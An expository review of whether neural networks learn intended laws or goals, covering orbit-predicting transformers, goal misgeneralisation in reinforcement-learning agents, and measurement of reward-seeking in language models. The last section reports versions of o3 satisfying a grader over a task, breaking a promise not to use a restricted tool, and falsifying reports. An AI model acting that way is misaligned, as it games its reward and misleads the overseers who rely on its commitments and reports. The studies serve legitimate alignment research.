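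Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because all five come from the same fine-tuned network and the search returns its best formula even when none fits well. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it is at most 0.001 in these data, so the second formula is practically constant at 0.54. The table shows convincingly that no simple law describes the predictions, but it does not show that the network contains five separate rules.

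### Orbits that fit more than one law

An orbit can be consistent with several laws of force. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a planet that moves at constant speed around a circle of radius 1. Gravity, which falls as 1/r² with distance r, could hold it there, and so could a spring-like force that grows in proportion to r. If both forces equal 1 at this distance, the two orbits are identical. The planet never reaches a distance of 2, where gravity would be 1/4 and the spring force would be 2.

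An elongated orbit distinguishes these two laws, because a spring force would put the sun at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus. The data of Vafa and colleagues contain many such orbits, but nothing that distinguishes Newton's law from Kepler's ellipses. A network can predict every orbit in the training set without calculating a force, by working out the ellipse from earlier positions and continuing along it. The two methods would give different predictions if the planets pulled noticeably on one another, but the simulation leaves out this pull. Which method the network uses therefore depends on its inductive bias.

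### Coordinates as unrelated symbols

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the missing law to three design choices. The first is the division into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Each bin has its own vector, which starts out random, so before training the vectors of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

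The network that Vafa and colleagues released encoded the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear formula to convert each bin's vector into its position, and the R² was 0.86. When they used the formula to redraw a circular orbit, the circle broke up into four blurred clouds.

To see what improves this map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves cut into bins. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the map followed

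1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33).

They fitted this formula to runs with 64 to 1,024 bins and 6,400 to 102,400 tokens. Within that range, the formula can be used to compare adding data with using fewer bins.

| Change | Training tokens | Bins | 1 − R² by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12,800 | 1,024 | 0.099 |
| Eight times more data | 102,400 | 1,024 | 0.009 |
| Eight times fewer bins | 12,800 | 128 | 0.006 |

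Using eight times fewer bins reduces the error by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of 11 for eight times more data. Getting the same reduction from data alone would take about 11 times more data. But wider bins also make the predictions coarser, so the best number of bins balances these two effects and increases with the amount of data.

The formula does not hold at the scale of the original experiment. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. Planetary orbits are not sine waves, and even with sine waves the improvement slowed in larger runs of up to 100 million tokens.

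Liu and colleagues think a network with a poor map of positions cannot learn gravity, because the force depends on distance. They acknowledge that the network might store positions in a form that a linear formula cannot recover. This seems likely to some extent, since a network that really confused nearby positions could not have predicted orbits so accurately.

### Small errors that grow

A designer can avoid the bins by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. The likely reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that small errors build up when the network forecasts many steps ahead, because it has to use its own predictions as inputs. Bins partly correct these errors by moving each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions. Without bins, nothing stops the errors from growing, and in Liu and colleagues'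 tests the predicted planet often crashed into the sun or flew off into space.

Their remedy was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of noise worked best. When the noise level and the number of bins were both tuned, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which agrees with what Vafa and colleagues had seen.

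This improved the forecasts, but the network still did not calculate forces precisely. Liu and colleagues attributed that to the context length, which is the number of earlier positions the network can use.

### Two positions or a hundred

Newton's law needs only the last two positions to predict the next. For a short time step t,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t².

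A planet moves on a circle of radius 1 around a star at the origin, in units where gravity accelerates it by 1 at that distance. In one time step of t = 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line for another step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull changes the first coordinate by −1 × 0.2² = −0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct next position to three decimals.

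Liu and colleagues trained transformers with contexts of different lengths and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from their internal vectors.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole history, as Kepler did, when it has a long context, but to calculate forces, as Newton did, when it has only two positions. Contexts in between gave intermediate results. The ellipse method also gave more accurate predictions, probably because errors in individual positions matter less when the network can use a hundred of them.

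Limiting the context to two positions builds in an important fact about mechanics, that earlier positions are irrelevant. It does not reveal how the pull depends on distance, so the network still has to learn that from the orbits. However, the measurement makes the result look more impressive than it is. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, all divided by t². A network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two must therefore have the force available in some form, so it is not surprising that a linear formula can recover it.

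The test is also easier than the original problem, because every star in these data has the same mass. If the star in the example were four times as heavy, the planet's next position would be (0.860, 0.199) instead of (0.980, 0.199), even with the same two earlier positions. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, where the mass varies, a network would need at least three positions to work out how strong the pull is. Liu and colleagues did not test their approach on such data. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning experiments, so it is unknown whether the network with a context of two would predict forces better from a few examples.

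In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu describes the ellipse-fitting network as having a valid model of the world, though not Newton's. Several models may do equally well if the only task is to predict planetary motion. Liu expects more varied tasks to favour Newton's law, since fitting ellipses does not help with chaotic motion. Liu also advises against a strict limit on context, because it would harm tasks such as generating long videos, and suggests an architecture in which only some attention heads are restricted to recent inputs.

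### Reading the force without retraining

Vafa and colleagues drew all their evidence from fine-tuned networks, and fine-tuning changes a network's weights. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge that the orbit network already had. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout. A linear readout is a linear formula fitted to the network's internal vectors while its weights stay fixed. The table shows the results on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

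| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear readout of the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The fully fine-tuned network even predicted that the sun pushes Jupiter away. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers, where the planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from individual neurons. They call this erasure, although the correlations fell by only about 0.15. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun, so the network could fit the data without keeping a rule that works for other stars.

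That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system but not the one that produced the five formulas, because there Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on thousands of systems with stars of many different masses. The comparison in the table may also favour the readout, because its training examples came from the same varied distribution as the network's original data.

The readout did not recover Newton's law in full either. The best formula that symbolic regression found for its predictions was 0.1/r² plus an extra term made of sines. In a shorter formula from the same search, the force grows with distance. In our solar system, the readout's correlation with the true force was only about 0.4 for Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70 per cent.

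These results show that poor performance after fine-tuning does not prove that a network lacks the relevant information. They also make it hard to accept the claim in the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* that the correct model is impossible to learn without the right biases, at least if an approximate version of the model counts. But a successful readout does not prove that the network uses Newton's law to make its predictions. When Liu's networks had a context of 100, they fitted ellipses to the orbits, yet a linear formula could still recover the force from the networks with an R² of about 0.9. Some information about the force may be a by-product of predicting positions well, whatever the method. Vafa and colleagues make the related point that a readout can't show which of several readable quantities a network relies on.

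In effect, Internò and colleagues measured whether the force is present in the network's vectors, while Vafa and colleagues measured whether further training would use it. The second measurement matters more to a designer who wants a network that predicts forces from a few examples, and ordinary fine-tuning did not produce such a network.

### Changing the pretraining

Better pretraining can improve fine-tuning somewhat. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and fine-tuned all the weights, but pretrained on only 100,000 orbits. They gave each network 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The ordinary network averaged 0.337. A second network predicted changes in the planet's position relative to its star, and had an extra training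 objective that linked each body's motion to the change in its internal vector from one time step to the next. It averaged 0.544.

The advantage remained when Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, with averages of 0.413 and 0.271. However, a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, so the predicted forces still pointed well away from the star. The comparison also uses only one pretraining run for each network.

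Christou and colleagues also tried a form of intermediate supervision. During pretraining, they had the network predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of position forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 and helped in all five pairs of runs, but its effect on force predictions was mixed.

A more drastic option is to build the idea of a force into the architecture. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Pablo Lemos and others, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with a graph neural network. Their network represented the bodies as nodes and had Newton's laws of motion built in, but it learned the bodies' masses and the force between them from the data. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) cites the contrast between this network and ordinary sequence models as a reason to match the architecture to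 the data. It also cautions that imposing physics too rigidly can suppress the effect researchers hope to find.

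## Agents that learn a different goal from the intended one

A network can predict orbits without using Newton's law because the training data fit more than one method of prediction. The same ambiguity affects networks that choose actions. If two goals require the same actions throughout training, good performance does not show which one the network has learned.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a network that acts. The network, called an agent, observes a situation and chooses an action, which changes the situation. When something the designer wants happens, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The agent is never told the correct action. Its policy is the function from its observations to its actions. The target function is a policy that pursues the designer's goal. A policy that pursues some other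 goal but earns the same reward in training is a proxy function.

### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing agents on levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or runs out of time. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, and agents trained on enough of them learn to play almost perfectly.

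Because the coin is always at the end, an agent that collects coins and an agent that runs to the right earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. An agent that got stuck or died in the new levels would instead show a failure of capability.

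The coin may still have had a small influence. An agent would sometimes run into the coin by accident even if the coin were invisible, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often.

They then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a growing share of the levels. When the coin was placed at random in 2 per cent of levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and the failure rate fell further as the share increased. An agent that misses the coin in these levels earns nothing, so the two policies earn different rewards. The result shows that the architecture can represent a coin-collecting policy and that training can find one. The original agents failed because nothing in their training levels favoured the coin over the right-hand end.

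Smaller variations in the coin's position can be enough to teach agents to pursue the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Small variations were not enough in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. The mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

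### Which goal the agent learned

An agent's behaviour can fit several goals. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the right-hand side, or for the tall wall at the end of every level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

These agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, so it is only roughly true that the network had a single goal of its own.

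Running right might not be a goal at all, since a fixed habit of pressing the right arrow and jumping over obstacles would look much the same. Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of one of a list of possible goals or by a simple rule that reacts to its surroundings. On artificial paths in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for mostly aimless paths. However, they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and the result depends on which goals and rules the researchers list. The CoinRun experiments rule out the coin as the main thing guiding the agents, but they do not establish that "move right" is the best description of what guides them instead.

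### Levels chosen by an adversary

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference, but that share is not enough for every task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose finding the cheese in a maze earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so training that stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible may produce this policy. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the mouse will usually fail.

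Their first theorem generalises this argument by showing that training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. The theorem does not establish how likely this result is. In the example, the levels determine the right goal, but an optimiser gains at most 1 per cent more reward by learning it.

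A different training objective can give the rare levels more weight. A policy's regret in a level is the highest reward any policy could get there minus the policy's own reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let a second program, the adversary, choose the training levels with the highest regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses levels where the cheese is elsewhere, because the mouse's regret there is 1.

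Their second theorem guarantees that this works if training is good enough. The agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible on every mixture of the available levels, including mixtures in which the proxy almost always fails.

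They tested both kinds of training in three grid mazes. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed before the agent learned the intended goal.

| Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Find the cheese | Go to the dish it usually lies on | 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

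In the corner maze, every adversarial method tested succeeded when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. The most successful method kept a collection of high-regret levels, made small edits to them and calculated the best possible reward exactly. Agents trained with it learned the intended goal in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the edits could create distinguishing levels, the editing method could succeed even if the original supply contained none.

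But researchers can rarely calculate the best possible reward exactly outside toy problems. The alternative is to estimate it as the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in a level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent that concentrates on keys rarely gets a high reward there by luck. The adversary then underestimates the regret in those levels and overlooks them.

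All these methods also need a reward that is correct in unusual levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to collect the coin without one. After ordinary training, it continued to learn on levels where the coin was not at the end, but received no rewards on them. The agent could learn from these levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which of them is the goal. The method's inductive bias must therefore have contributed to the agent's choice of the coin.

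### Why training favours the proxy

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem in CoinRun, because an agent that runs to the right gets a perfect score on new levels as long as the coin is at the end. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

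Underspecification explains why training can return the wrong policy, but not why Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several random starts. They suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy if it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Their version of keys and chests illustrates the second case. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that kept looking for keys did well. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Some tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys they had.

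Networks can also favour one feature over another when both seem equally easy to see. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze, where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour and shape identified the reward equally well in training, so choosing by one is an error only if the designer intended the other.

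The preference for simple features is easier to measure in classification. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label. In one, each example is a list of numbers. A single threshold on one of these numbers separates the two classes. On each of the others, the classes alternate across five bands, so a classifier using that number would need four thresholds.

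After training the networks, researchers randomised some of the input features so that these no longer carried information about the label. They then measured the probability that a network scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. Randomising the simplest feature lowered this probability to 0.5, while randomising all the others left it at 1.0, so the networks had learned to use only the simplest feature. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features did not change it.

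The complex features in these datasets would have been a useful backup when the simple one became unreliable. But once a network classifies every example correctly with the simple feature, the loss is low and the gradient is small, so training does little to make the network use the complex ones. A similar explanation is plausible for CoinRun, where running right already earns nearly all the reward, but it is less certain because nobody defined in advance how simple each policy was. Researchers also disagree about whether such a bias toward simplicity comes mainly from gradient descent or from the architecture, as they do for image classifiers.

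In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier results relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can cause harm even without a shortcut in the data. If one group of examples is harder for the network than another, its accuracy can differ between the groups even when both are equally common in training.

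*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives the most direct evidence for reinforcement learning. An agent had to find cheese, which was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. It first learned to move up and left at random, then to go to the corner region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each stage the regret fell and the local learning coefficient, which Cullen and colleagues used to compare solutions for modular addition, rose. By this measure the corner policy was simpler than the final one, and the agent learned it earlier even though the cheese could be anywhere in most episodes. With fewer of those episodes, training would push the agent less strongly towards the final policy.

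Simplicity may not fully explain which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 new environments. They identify salient features as an important influence on how the agents generalise. A feature can stand out without being simple, and what an agent learned on earlier tasks could affect which features stand out on later ones.

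### When the proxy is the grader

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or a program, and an automated grader scores it, for example by running tests on the code. The grader usually gives high scores to what the developer wants, so a model could learn either to do what the developer wants or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly.

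*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader's preferences affect its behaviour. A belief here is information that the model acts on as if it were true. In one example, a late version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was asked for a random odd number, next to some stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

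Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model can act on its expectations about a grader without writing them down, and it may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which a model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so what looked like loyalty to the user was an attempt to satisfy the grader.

They therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that describe a world in which a certain fact is true. The documents describe only what the grader or someone else prefers and leave out how AI models respond, so that a model can't simply imitate those responses.

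An early version of the method changed one belief at a time and did not work. To test it, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help the user might adopt the grader's preference because it assumes the user shares it.

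The final method puts the two preferences in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy).

If the copies use comprehensions in 80 and 30 per cent of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that keeps to its own style has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users' preferences has a negative gap.

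Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on models with a known bias. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party the copy had learned to please. The gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests.

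### Promises and graders in o3

The main experiments used several versions of o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On three coding style choices, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions simply absorb the documents better or defer more to everyone.

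Højmark and colleagues also tested a higher-stakes conflict. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't complete the task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

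| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

The individual percentages are harder to interpret than the differences. The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned from any documents, so being told that the grader rewards task completion hardly changed its behaviour. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because honesty comes up so often in the documents.

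The late version's behaviour is hard to explain as an attempt to do what the leadership wants, because in each set of documents the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The experiment cannot show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also cannot completely rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favours the grader. The results apply to coding and similar tasks, and to versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaves.

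The instilled beliefs are also artificial. It would be very odd for OpenAI's leadership to insist on a style of quotation marks, and the fine-tuning deliberately left out two steps that normally stop a model from bringing up its new knowledge too often. The measure therefore shows what a model does when a conflict between grader and developer is unusually prominent. It is weak evidence of how often a model would notice such a conflict by itself.

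A first attempt to find the effect in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model more reward-seeking, but it does not refute the result for o3, since the models and their training differ.

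### More variety in training

In CoinRun, more varied levels removed the proxy, but for language models, more variety might have the opposite effect. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

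Training in more varied environments could favor a strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, over habits that each work in only one environment. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates split evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 100 updates, but with 1,000 environments it gets one. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 updates in both cases. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. The variety required grows roughly as a power of how rare it was.

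Training in more varied environments removes a proxy goal only if, in some of the new environments, pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Moving the coin lowers the reward for a policy of always running right. But a policy of doing whatever the grader rewards scores well in every environment where the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks would be enough to remove reward-seeking.

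The argument applies to more than reward-seeking, though. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a reader objected that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of understanding and carrying out instructions, which developers hope varied training will teach. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that widely useful patterns of thought may also favour a model that seeks reward only to further a long-term goal of its own. It suggests that the extra reasoning such a model needs might fade if training never uses it.

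The general strategy a model learns may depend on its starting point. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect: when two behaviours earn the same reward, training can amplify the one the model already favours. If a model starts by following the user's intention nine times as often as it considers the grader, training has nine times as many chances to reinforce following the user. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives less than its actions, so developers could encourage good motives without lowering the reward.

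Some evidence suggests that varied training can help. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. The resulting models were tested on more than 50 alignment benchmarks and did better on most of them than models trained with the same amount of computing but without this data. The gains extended beyond the situations used in training, so memorisation alone does not explain them. However, a model that had learned to recognise what graders reward, rather than acquiring the traits themselves, could also do well on these benchmarks. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the tests after changing what the models believe about the grader.
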